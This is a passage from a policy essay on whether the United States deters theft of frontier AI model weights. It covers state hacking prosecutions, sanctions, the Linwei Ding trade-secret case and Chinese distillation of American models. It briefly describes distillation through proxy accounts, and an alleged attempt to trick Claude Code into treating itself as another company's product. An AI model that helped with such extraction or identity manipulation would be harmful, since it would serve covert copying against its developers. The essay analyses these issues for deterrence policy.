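Yanjun Xu, an MSS officer in Jiangsu province, collected secrets from aerospace companies. In April 2018 he went to Belgium to meet an engineer from GE Aviation, an American jet engine maker, whom he believed he was recruiting. The engineer was cooperating with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested Xu. That October he became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States. A jury convicted him in November 2021, and a year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

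He served only part of it, because in November 2024 the United States exchanged him and another Chinese prisoner for three Americans. Earlier, during the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, Obama conditionally pardoned Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian who had pleaded guilty to hacking an engineering company in Vermont. A government whose officer is imprisoned abroad can often negotiate his release, so it loses him for less time than his full sentence.

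Xu's case resembles weight theft through an insider more closely than any of the hacking cases do. An officer who recruits an employee of an AI company may need to meet them in person, and any meeting outside the officer's own country carries the risk of arrest that Xu took. An intelligence service can reduce this risk by inviting the employee to its own country or by avoiding meetings, but that probably makes recruitment slower and less reliable.

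### Naming China over Microsoft Exchange

In early 2021 hackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, widely used email server software, to get into organisations around the world. Microsoft disclosed the activity in March and called the group Hafnium. An FBI official later said that more than 12,700 American organisations had been compromised, according to Help Net Security's *Alleged Chinese hacker extradited to US over cyberattacks targeting COVID-19 research* (2026).

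On 19 July 2021 the United States blamed hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). Britain, the European Union, NATO, Japan and several others issued statements the same day, though the EU said only that the attacks had come from Chinese territory. It was the broadest joint accusation against China up to that time, but it included no sanctions. China denied responsibility.

Four years of public blame do not seem to have stopped Hafnium, which Microsoft now calls Silk Typhoon. Some researchers believe that the group carried out the BRICKSTORM intrusions that Google described in September 2025.

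The United States eventually gained custody of one of the men it holds responsible. Xu Zewei, whose case is unrelated to Yanjun Xu's, worked for a Shanghai company that prosecutors call an MSS contractor. Italian police arrested him at Milan's Malpensa airport in July 2025 as he arrived on holiday with his wife, and Italy extradited him in April 2026. Punto Informatico's *Estradato negli USA hacker del gruppo Silk Typhoon* reports that he pleaded not guilty and could face over 100 years in prison if convicted on all counts. His lawyer had earlier said the police had the wrong man. The Straits Times' *Italy extradites suspected Chinese hacker wanted by US authorities* reports that China accused Washington of "fabricating charges through political manipulation" and told Italy to correct its mistake.

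His alleged accomplice, Zhang Yu, is still free. In October 2026 the State Department offered $10 million for his capture (Fadda 2026, *Taglia da 10 milioni su Zhang Yu*). Brett Leatherman of the FBI warned Chinese hackers that they lose the protection they have at home when they cross a border (AsiaOne, *Chinese hackers vulnerable to US arrest if they travel, FBI official says*). The warning is credible, but hackers can avoid the risk by staying in China.

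### Salt Typhoon and the trade truce

In a years-long campaign known as Salt Typhoon, Chinese hackers got into American and foreign telephone companies and reportedly reached the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. On 17 January 2025, three days before President Biden left office, the Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company it accused of direct involvement and a Shanghai hacker it linked to a break-in at the Treasury. Two weeks earlier, it had sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing firm it tied to a different campaign.

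In March 2025 the Justice Department charged twelve Chinese nationals. Eight of them worked for i-Soon, a private hacking company whose internal files had leaked a year earlier, and two were officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. Prosecutors said i-Soon charged the government roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. All twelve were at large when the department announced the charges.

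In October 2025 the United States and China agreed on a trade truce. In early December the Financial Times, citing several officials and others familiar with the matter, reported that Washington had halted plans to sanction the MSS over Salt Typhoon to avoid endangering the truce, and would also not enact major new export controls on China. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the White House did not immediately comment. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) quotes an American official who said that the administration sought good trade relations without compromising on security, which neither confirms nor denies the report.

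The report is plausible, since it describes a choice much like the one in December 2018. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Axios that earlier administrations had also often limited action against China during economic negotiations. At the time, the Trump administration had made no public response to Salt Typhoon, and in November federal regulators had repealed security rules for telephone companies adopted in response to the campaign.

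It would be wrong to conclude that the truce stopped everything. In 2026 the United States took these steps against Chinese hackers, besides extraditing Xu Zewei:

- In August the Justice Department seized the internet domains of QScan and QTRouter, the hacking platforms of the Nanjing contractor from the previous section. The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* reports intrusions at three Energy Department laboratories in September 2024 and failed attempts on the Senate's networks as late as March 2026.
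- In October it seized seven domains that hackers working for Integrity Technology Group allegedly used.
- In the same month the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer who took AI secrets, according to ETV Bharat's *Beijing Blasts US Sanctions On 5 Chinese Firms Tied To Ex-Google Engineer* (2026).

These measures are narrower than sanctions on the MSS would have been. Sanctions on the MSS might have hurt it little, because an intelligence agency has little need of American banks. Their main effect would have been to show that Washington was willing to damage relations with China over a hack, and the reported decision not to impose them showed that it was not.

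The contractor Integrity Technology Group sells to Chinese security agencies and can apparently survive US sanctions that cut it off from American customers. *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure* (Zhang, 2026) recounts the firm's history from an FBI affidavit. In September 2024 the FBI dismantled a network of more than 200,000 infected devices that investigators linked to the firm, and the sanctions followed in January 2025. In March 2026 investigators found a server that still hosted one of the firm's hacking tools, and the login page of another tool was still online that September.

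Enforcement at home has also had gaps. In August 2026 a House of Representatives inquiry found that three Chinese state-owned telecom companies still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States, despite years of federal crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in the routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

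### Why smaller adversaries pay more

The United States has treated Iran more harshly. Prosecutors first charged members of the Mabna Institute, an Iranian organisation that stole research from universities, in March 2018. They unsealed a new indictment in August 2026, and within days the Treasury sanctioned alleged Iranian hackers as part of a much larger economic campaign against Tehran (Starks 2026, *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of ‘economic D-Day’*). Soon afterwards Montenegro extradited Amir Barati, an alleged member of the institute, to the United States (Arghire 2026, *In Rare Move, Alleged Iranian State Hacker Extradited to US*).

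Iran can do little to harm American trade, but China buys American crops, supplies rare earths that American industry needs, and can punish American companies that operate there. Goldsmith and Williams give this risk of retaliation as a likely reason why the United States charged the APT10 hackers without also imposing sanctions. Washington therefore risks the most economic harm when it punishes China, which is also the state best able to steal and use frontier weights. In the inequality, r is much lower for China than for Iran even when the evidence is equally good.

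Nye's idea of entanglement is that trade ties restrain an attacker. Trade ties between China and the United States may discourage China from an open rupture, but they also make the United States less willing to punish it.

### Do indictments deter?

Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, and Williams, a China specialist at Yale, called the indictment strategy "a magnificent failure" if judged by its stated aims. A charged hacker cannot travel freely and may be embarrassed, while his government gains billions of dollars in commercial benefits and a great deal of information on Americans. They see no reason why burdens on a few individuals would change a state's policy.

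They attribute the decline after 2014 mainly to Xi's crackdown on freelance hacking and to hackers learning to hide their tracks or their links to the state. They also think indictments can do harm, because a government that publishes its losses and does little about them shows other states that it cannot or will not hit back. Williams repeated the criticism in 2020, when prosecutors charged four Chinese officers with stealing the records of the credit agency Equifax. Writing for Brookings, he called the charges a "hopelessly anemic response".

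Hinck and Maurer, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, studied the same record more systematically. They found 24 cases between 2014 and 2019 in which American prosecutors had charged people for hacking or online influence operations on behalf of a foreign state, or in which there was reason to believe a state was responsible. The cases covered 93 people from China, Iran, Russia, Syria and North Korea, of whom only 6%, or about six, had been arrested.

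They agree with the critics that the charges do not appear to cost adversaries enough to make them stop. They disagree about whether stopping them is the only goal worth counting. In their view charges also have these uses:

- They settle doubts about attribution, because prosecutors must be ready to prove their claims in court.
- They frighten contractors, who may want to travel or work abroad, and may make it harder for governments to recruit them.
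- They give allies something to support, as the twelve countries did in December 2018.
- They show which acts the United States regards as unacceptable.

Bund's *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (2020) makes a similar point. It compares the 2014 charges with those over the Equifax hack and finds that prosecutors in the later case were addressing audiences beyond China's leaders.

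The evidence for these gains is uneven. Allied support grew: there was no joint statement in 2014, but twelve countries joined one in 2018 and a larger group did in 2021. But when Hinck and Maurer wrote, no ally had brought its own charges accusing a state of hacking. Boyusec closed after its employees were charged, but its staff may have moved to other firms. An expert quoted by The Indian Express says the number of Chinese companies offering specialised hacking services has grown rapidly over the past decade, so fear of indictment has evidently not made contractors scarce.

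Some targets have responded to shaming with more hacking. Russia's military intelligence agency hacked the bodies investigating Russian doping and the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal, apparently to discredit them. Hinck and Maurer see this as a sign that shaming put pressure on Russia.

In an experiment at Israeli day-care centres, more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine for doing so, because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. A state that expects only a few indictments and an angry statement may likewise decide to accept them and keep hacking.

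Just Security's *Disrupt, Don't Indict* argues that the United States should stop charging foreign state hackers and interfere with their operations instead. Charges and disruption can be combined, since the seizures of 2026 relied on warrants from judges. Disruption also has limits. The FBI took down Integrity Technology Group's network of infected devices in 2024 and had to act against it again two years later.

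This disagreement has limited importance for weight theft. Both sides accept that indictments alone have not changed a major state's policy. The gains that Hinck and Maurer describe would make an operation somewhat more expensive or its staff harder to find, but in the first section's example, the operation's cost hardly affected the decision.

Prosecutions also come late. Hackers stole the records of nearly 80 million customers of the health insurer Anthem in a breach disclosed in 2015, and prosecutors charged one named Chinese national in May 2019 (Lawfare). Xu Zewei first appeared in an American court about five years after his last alleged offence. At that pace, a thief who stole a model's weights would probably have replaced them with a better model's before any court heard the case.

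### What never enters the record

As with weight theft, the public record leaves out both the thefts that threats prevented and those that nobody noticed. Suppose a state is considering 100 thefts. If threats deter 40 and victims discover half of the other 60, the public sees 30 thefts. The public also sees 30 if threats deter none but the hackers have improved and victims discover only 30%. The number of known thefts alone therefore cannot show whether threats worked.

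Healey and Snyder lean towards the first explanation for the years after 2015, and Goldsmith and Williams lean towards the second. FireEye's lower revenue suggests that hackers really did attack less, but it doesn't explain why.

Secret responses are also missing from the public record. If Cyber Command damaged a Chinese group's servers after a theft, the group might hold back because of the damage, and outsiders would credit an indictment or a speech instead. Goldsmith and Williams admit that they cannot judge how indictments work alongside covert operations.

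The record also contains very few severe penalties. The United States has charged individuals, sanctioned contractors and expelled diplomats, but it is not publicly known to have cut a major economy off from chips, markets or finance because of a hack. The episodes show that mild penalties did not stop state hacking, but they provide much less evidence about harsh ones, which Washington has kept in reserve or, as in 2018 and apparently 2025, decided were too damaging to use.

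### From trade secrets to model weights

The clearest partial success came in 2015, when the United States combined indictments, a specific threat of sanctions and a deadline. China gave up, or at least reduced, a kind of theft it could do without. Much of it served individual companies, and some was probably the work of officers earning money on the side, a practice Xi wanted to stop for his own reasons. A theft of frontier weights would be a planned operation that the leadership wanted, so a crackdown on such officers would not prevent it.

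The break-ins that continued after the promise resemble weight theft more closely. FireEye's list of corporate victims from September 2015 to June 2016 includes four firms connected with making semiconductors, an American aerospace company, a high-technology company whose navigation software the hackers were collecting, and two firms with information about American military projects. In several cases FireEye saw no data leave the network. Many of these technologies have both military and commercial uses, as a frontier model would, and FireEye notes that this makes it difficult to say whether a given theft is commercial.

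FireEye described the threat after 2014 as "less voluminous but more focused", which is little improvement for a company that holds one extremely valuable file. A frontier laboratory would actually be in more danger if hackers who had given up less valuable targets moved on to it.

Washington tolerated the theft of trade secrets and telephone records to keep relations with Beijing stable, but it might not tolerate the theft of a model it considered vital to its military position. As of late 2026, however, it had delayed or avoided its harsher options whenever trade talks were under way, and Chinese officials had no example of the United States responding to the theft of something as valuable as a frontier model.

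## How governments have responded to the taking of AI technology

The closest precedents for a theft of frontier weights are two smaller losses. A Google engineer copied confidential plans for the computers that train AI models, and US agencies say Chinese companies trained their own models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. The US government prosecuted the engineer and imposed sanctions on his company. It accused the Chinese companies in public and threatened them with sanctions, but by late November 2026 it was not publicly known to have penalised any of them for distillation.

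### The engineer who copied Google's plans

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files, which described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a custom networking component. These files were further from a working capability than stolen weights would be, because a company using them to build a model would still have had to obtain the chips, gather data and do the training.

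A start-up in China offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded a company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. Prosecutors alleged that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google identity card to make it seem he was at the office. Late that year he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. He wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level", according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

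In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out the economic espionage convictions on 20 August.

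According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, as the charge requires. Ding applied to the Shanghai programme months after that period, so his application is weak evidence of what he intended when he copied the files.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The judge called the theft systematic and brazen, and said the standard range of zero to six months understated its seriousness. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage convictions, the Associated Press reports. Ding is appealing against the remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned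 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Yanjun Xu, the Chinese intelligence officer who sought jet-engine secrets, received 20 years in prison. Prosecutors showed that Xu worked for a state, but they did not convince the judge that Ding meant to help one. An employee who took weights for a foreign intelligence service would risk a much longer sentence than Ding's if investigators found messages or payments connecting the two. The service could reduce that risk by posing as a private investor, so that the employee never knew which government he was helping.

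### Sanctions on the engineer's backers

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. MiraclePlus, founded by the former Microsoft executive Lu Qi, is a well-known backer of Chinese start-ups. The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan and says Washington gave it no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

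The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law against foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets. It had first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian dealer, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)).

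This law may be more useful than prosecution in cases of weight theft. The State Department did not have to convince a jury that Ding meant to help Beijing, and it could reach companies that never appeared in an American court. A closed model's weights are a trade secret, so the law could also apply to a company that received a stolen copy and to its investors, but it would do little to an intelligence agency that kept the copy for itself.

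China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It added that China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

### From company complaints to a government accusation

Distillation drew a much larger political reaction. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. OpenAI and Google also reported large attempts to copy their models' abilities this way.

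The White House adopted the complaint on 23 April in a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios said that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum promised that the government would share information with American developers and help them work out defences, but on punishment only that it would "explore a range of measures". A day later the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about the three companies, and sent Beijing a formal message.

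Congress moved at the same time. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, and a week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to none (The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026)). The bill would work in stages:

- Within 180 days, the government would have to identify foreign entities that extract abilities from American models, and the networks of fraudulent accounts that help them.
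- It would publish a list of the attackers and report to Congress, with yearly updates for three years.
- A committee led by the Commerce Department would vote on whether to add each of them to the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology.
- The president could also freeze their property in the United States, but would not have to.

The Just Security article, which favours sanctions, argues that the president's discretion over whether to impose a penalty is an advantage. The president can offer to withhold the penalty if the company stops, whereas an automatic penalty leaves nothing to bargain with. But the same discretion lets a president do nothing, and the article concedes that American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property have long been disappointing.

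The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would require $35 million in spending up to 2031. No one on the committee opposed the bill, but its progress has been slow. Huizenga drafted an amendment to attach the whole text to a larger bill, and Just Security expected that the annual defence bill might include it. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the Act. By then there was also a separate bipartisan bill that would have federal experts write guidance on stopping distillation (Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would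 develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### The threat of sanctions

In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that rivalled the leading American ones. Kratsios said the government had evidence that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 (Johnson (2026), *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). The same week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models, the most explicit threat any senior official had made in the dispute.

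China quickly rejected claims that its developers had used distillation unfairly and warned that it would retaliate against any penalties on its AI companies, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. The United States therefore had to consider what China might do to American companies before punishing a Chinese one.

American industry was also divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted government action against the misuse of American models, but dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. The government could punish Moonshot without banning open models, but either step could hurt American companies that had built products on Kimi. Just Security warns that freezing the assets of Chinese developers would raise hard legal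 questions for those companies and affect payments and hosting contracts.

### What the three agencies alleged

The US government gave its fullest account in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal agency for cyber defence. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that since at least late 2024 the six had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the agencies, the companies hid behind proxies known as "transfer stations" and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for whole teams to share. The agencies also said that MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

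The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. In the spring, Just Security had judged that the public record did not show how much any one laboratory depended on distillation, because most of the evidence came from the American companies that complained. The advisory added the government's authority and listed models for several of the Chinese companies.

Some of its details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek copied from American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating its models that year, which may explain the discrepancy, but a sceptical foreign government could use it to question the other claims.

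In their advisory, the agencies make a cautious claim about the Chinese state, that the companies "likely" acted "with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" as American intelligence analysts normally do, they meant a probability of roughly 55 to 80%. Under international law, a state is responsible for a company's conduct if it instructed, directed or controlled it, but normally not if it merely knew about it. The agencies therefore accuse Beijing of tolerating the copying.

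Its three immediate recommendations were that American AI companies look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share what they find with one another. These are measures of denial, which make distillation less rewarding but don't punish anyone.

### Whether any penalty followed

Four months after Bessent's threat, the government was not publicly known to have acted on it. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that the Commerce Department added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and 23 November 2026. That period includes the months when the White House and the three agencies were making their accusations.

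Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was on the list before the dispute began, and its case suggests that listing does not stop distillation. The agencies say that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, when it had been on the list for months. Listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips, but it does not stop the company from opening accounts through a proxy, and a company already under the penalty has less reason to fear it.

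Alibaba came closest to being penalised. On 23 November the US Commerce Department blacklisted its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, and six other companies (Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*). But the official reason was the risk that these companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted any. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times notes in *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* that the listing described no specific violation by Apex.

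Courts can also limit a government's response. According to the same article, the Pentagon had put Alibaba on a list of companies that it says support China's military, and in late October an American judge blocked some of the resulting restrictions. A company that a government accuses of holding stolen weights could also sue, and the government might have to choose between losing the case and revealing how it knew about the weights.

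Trade relations probably explain part of the delay. The long gap in listings began in the month of the US-China trade truce, and the Financial Times had reported that Washington would avoid major new export controls to protect it. In September 2026, the month of the advisory, the two governments also agreed to open a dialogue on AI. Sanctions on China's best-known AI companies would have been an awkward start to it. No direct evidence ties the absence of penalties to the talks, and diplomacy did not stop all sanctions, since those over Ding came only a few weeks after the agreement. Washington has tended to choose smaller targets. In October it punished a start-up and its alleged backers, and the seven companies it listed in November were all in Southeast Asia.

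### What has slowed the copying

A Reuters story from late November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), suggests that American companies' own defences have had more effect than the government's threats. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model that month but missed the date, partly because better safeguards had made distillation harder, according to a person familiar with the matter. This evidence is anonymous and concerns only one company, but it supports the agencies' claim that distillation matters a lot to these laboratories. Z.AI did release a smaller model on 23 November, which it says performs as well as models several times its size.

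The Commerce Department has also restricted Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres, through a licensing rule in force since 19 November. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The rule targets a way round the chip controls, and the government did not present it as a punishment for distillation.

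These measures both raise and lower the incentive to steal weights. Harder distillation and slower training make stolen weights more valuable to a state (V in the first section's inequality), but a state with too few chips can make less use of them. The first effect is probably stronger for an intelligence service, because running a model for a limited number of analysts takes far less computing power than training one. A successful defence against distillation could therefore lead a determined government to target the laboratories' networks and staff.

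Some American politicians already see the gap between American and Chinese models as a security problem. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cites an American developer's finding that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The committees describe Mythos Preview as having been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The report recommends that Washington impose costs on illicit extraction, which suggests that, as of 20 November, the committees did not think Washington had done enough.

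### The officials who would pursue the case

The threat of punishment also depends on having investigators. In 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop foreign adversaries from illegally acquiring sensitive technology. It brought together the FBI, Homeland Security investigators and 14 federal prosecutors' offices in 12 metropolitan regions (MeriTalk's *Justice, Commerce Security Leaders to Head New Tech Strike Force*). The New York Times reported the strike force's disbandment in early December 2026.

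On 13 October Attorney General Todd Blanche also created a Super Intelligence Task Force in the Justice Department to coordinate cases against foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse advanced AI (ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*). Its remit overlaps with the strike force's, since Blanche wants it to help keep critical AI technologies away from bad actors, but it also covers fraud and other domestic crime. A foreign intelligence service could not tell from the outside whether the change had weakened American investigators or only moved them. If experienced export-control investigators did leave, the United States is probably less likely to trace a theft to the right state.

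Officials say they take state theft seriously. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force. After its first meeting, he called both commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" of the AI race (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). He spoke shortly after the arrest of a Saudi engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, but he didn't say a state was behind that case.

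### What a state planning a weight theft could infer

The two precedents differ from a weight theft in several ways that affect how a government would respond.

| | The Ding case | Distillation | State theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker gets | Plans for AI computers | An imitation of some abilities | The model itself |
| Who takes it | An employee with his own start-up | Companies, "likely" with Beijing's awareness | A state agency, or people working for it |
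| Method | Copying files he could open at work | Paid accounts, many of them disguised | Break-in or recruited insider |
| Main rules broken | Trade-secret law | The developers' terms of use | Laws on hacking, trade secrets and espionage |
| Known US response | A prison sentence of under a year; sanctions on five companies | Accusations and a threat of sanctions | None so far |

A cynical planner would start with the last row, where the United States, through three agencies, accused six companies by name but did not punish them. The evidence was unusually easy to get, because the copying took place on the American companies' own service over almost two years. If Washington held back then, it might also hold back after a secret intrusion that was harder to prove. The planner could also argue that China's threat of reprisals would be just as strong after a weight theft.

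That reading relies too heavily on one precedent. Six companies escaped punishment, but one government made that decision during one set of trade negotiations, so the planner has learned much less than it could have from six separate decisions. Some reasons for restraint over distillation also would not apply to the theft of weights.

The law would be clearer in a case of weight theft than in one of distillation. The advisory accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique in AI research, and the companies' main offence was to break terms of use and disguise who they were. Breaking into a laboratory to copy its weights is a serious crime under American law, whoever does it, so officials would not have to explain why they were treating an ordinary practice as an attack.

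American companies would also be less divided over the theft of weights than they were over distillation. Many use cheap Chinese models or sell chips and cloud services to Chinese customers, so they had reason to oppose broad penalties for it. Hardly any would defend a foreign agency that had broken into a laboratory, and every frontier developer would fear being next. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's unanimous vote shows how much support there already was for punishing distillation, the lesser offence.

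Weight theft would also cause a greater loss than distillation. A thief could get a model that its developer had judged too dangerous to release, and the House committees were alarmed when an open Chinese model only approached that level. Finally, a state agency would have taken the weights, so the US government could accuse Beijing of the theft itself, rather than of probably knowing about it, as with distillation.

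A government planning to steal model weights should expect a harsher response than distillation drew. If the United States can trace the theft, it seems likely to make a public accusation, bring criminal charges against the people involved, and sanction any company that used the stolen model. It has taken each of these steps in response to less serious acts. Whether Washington would impose a penalty that seriously hurt a major economy is harder to predict, because it has avoided such penalties when trade was at stake and already restricts advanced chips, the obvious thing to withhold.

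So far, the consequences of taking AI technology have fallen on an engineer, a start-up and an investment firm, not on any government. An intelligence agency that stole model weights and shared them with no company would give Washington few targets of that kind. Its strongest reason to hesitate would therefore be the chance that this theft, unlike the others, would make the American government willing to confront the state itself.

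## Whether stealing a frontier model could be treated as an escalation

A government that confronted another state over stolen weights would be escalating, meaning that it would answer the theft with something more severe. Governments have seldom escalated over hacking. Marks (2019), in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, quotes Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, who describes an emerging consensus that cyberattacks are, if anything, less escalatory than other attacks. The research behind that consensus mostly covers spying and disruption of modest importance. Some writers on AI strategy expect governments to treat the most advanced models as a matter of national survival. If governments do, a theft could draw a much harsher response than earlier thefts did.

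### How states have answered hacking

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted cyber incidents between rival states. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), they found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 active rivalries, and it was limited in scale and frequency.

In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen used a later version of the data to study how victims responded. The data cover 272 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, more than half of them espionage. Victims answered 89 of them, about a third, with a cyber operation of their own within a year. Most of these replies (54) were minor, such as defacing a website or briefly flooding it with traffic. In 25 of the other 35 cases, the United States was reacting to repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. Replies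 were rarely more severe than the original operation, and espionage led to little escalation.

Another version of the dataset runs to 2020 and contains 433 incidents, 61% of them espionage, according to Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. The researchers rate each incident from 1 (probing a network) to 10 (mass death). A few incidents are rated 5 or 6, and none is rated higher.

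The figures cover only known intrusions, and the count of replies leaves out sanctions and indictments. The severity scale measures harm done to the victim, so a theft that damaged nothing would probably get a middling score however much it helped the thief. Most importantly, before 2021 no government had lost an AI model that it thought might decide which country was militarily dominant, so a long record of mild responses to lesser losses is only weak evidence of how a government would respond to losing one.

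### Surveys and war games

In 2019 Schneider and the political scientist Sarah Kreps published survey experiments on how the public reacts to attacks that do the same damage by different means. People were less willing to retaliate against a cyber operation than against a physical attack with the same effects, according to *Responding to Uncertainty*, which adds that nobody is sure why. Support for retaliation seems to depend on the scale of the attack. A president who wanted to overlook a theft of weights might therefore face little public pressure to retaliate, at least until voters saw the loss as large.

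In a larger experiment, described in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), Jensen and Valeriano surveyed 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel about a crisis between two invented nuclear-armed countries, Green and Purple, that were rivals in a territorial dispute. They randomly varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose a cyber response. They conclude that people who can harm a rival through cyberspace tend not to choose military force.

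Other results are less clear. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports an experiment in which 800 people recruited online chose to limit escalation about 43% of the time, though the result seemed to depend on the type of government involved.

Government officials may reason differently from the public, which seems to see hacking as milder than a physical attack. Schneider analysed American war games played between 2011 and 2016 and found that officials used offensive cyber weapons only after conventional strikes had begun, because they worried about raising the risk of nuclear escalation. Both attitudes produce restraint, but only the officials' attitude would make a state hesitate to break into another's laboratories. However, the officials were considering attacks on an enemy's systems, and may have been much less worried about spying.

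### Why hacking seldom escalates

*Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, by Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, gives the most developed explanation of why cyber operations rarely escalate. Because these operations are secret and deniable, a victim has time to think before it has to respond. Governments may also not want to launch an attack that reveals their access to a rival's networks, since that access is valuable for intelligence. The Lonergans allow for a narrow exception where hacking touches the systems that control nuclear weapons.

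Secrecy could also calm a dispute over stolen weights, provided neither government made the theft public. The value of intelligence discourages states from using their access to cause damage, but it does not discourage theft, because intelligence is the reason they seek access.

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that whether hacking escalates a conflict depends on the circumstances. In fairly peaceful times, it works as a "pressure-release valve" because it gives leaders a non-lethal way to respond. In June 2019, for example, Iran shot down an American drone, and the United States retaliated with a limited cyber operation instead of air strikes.

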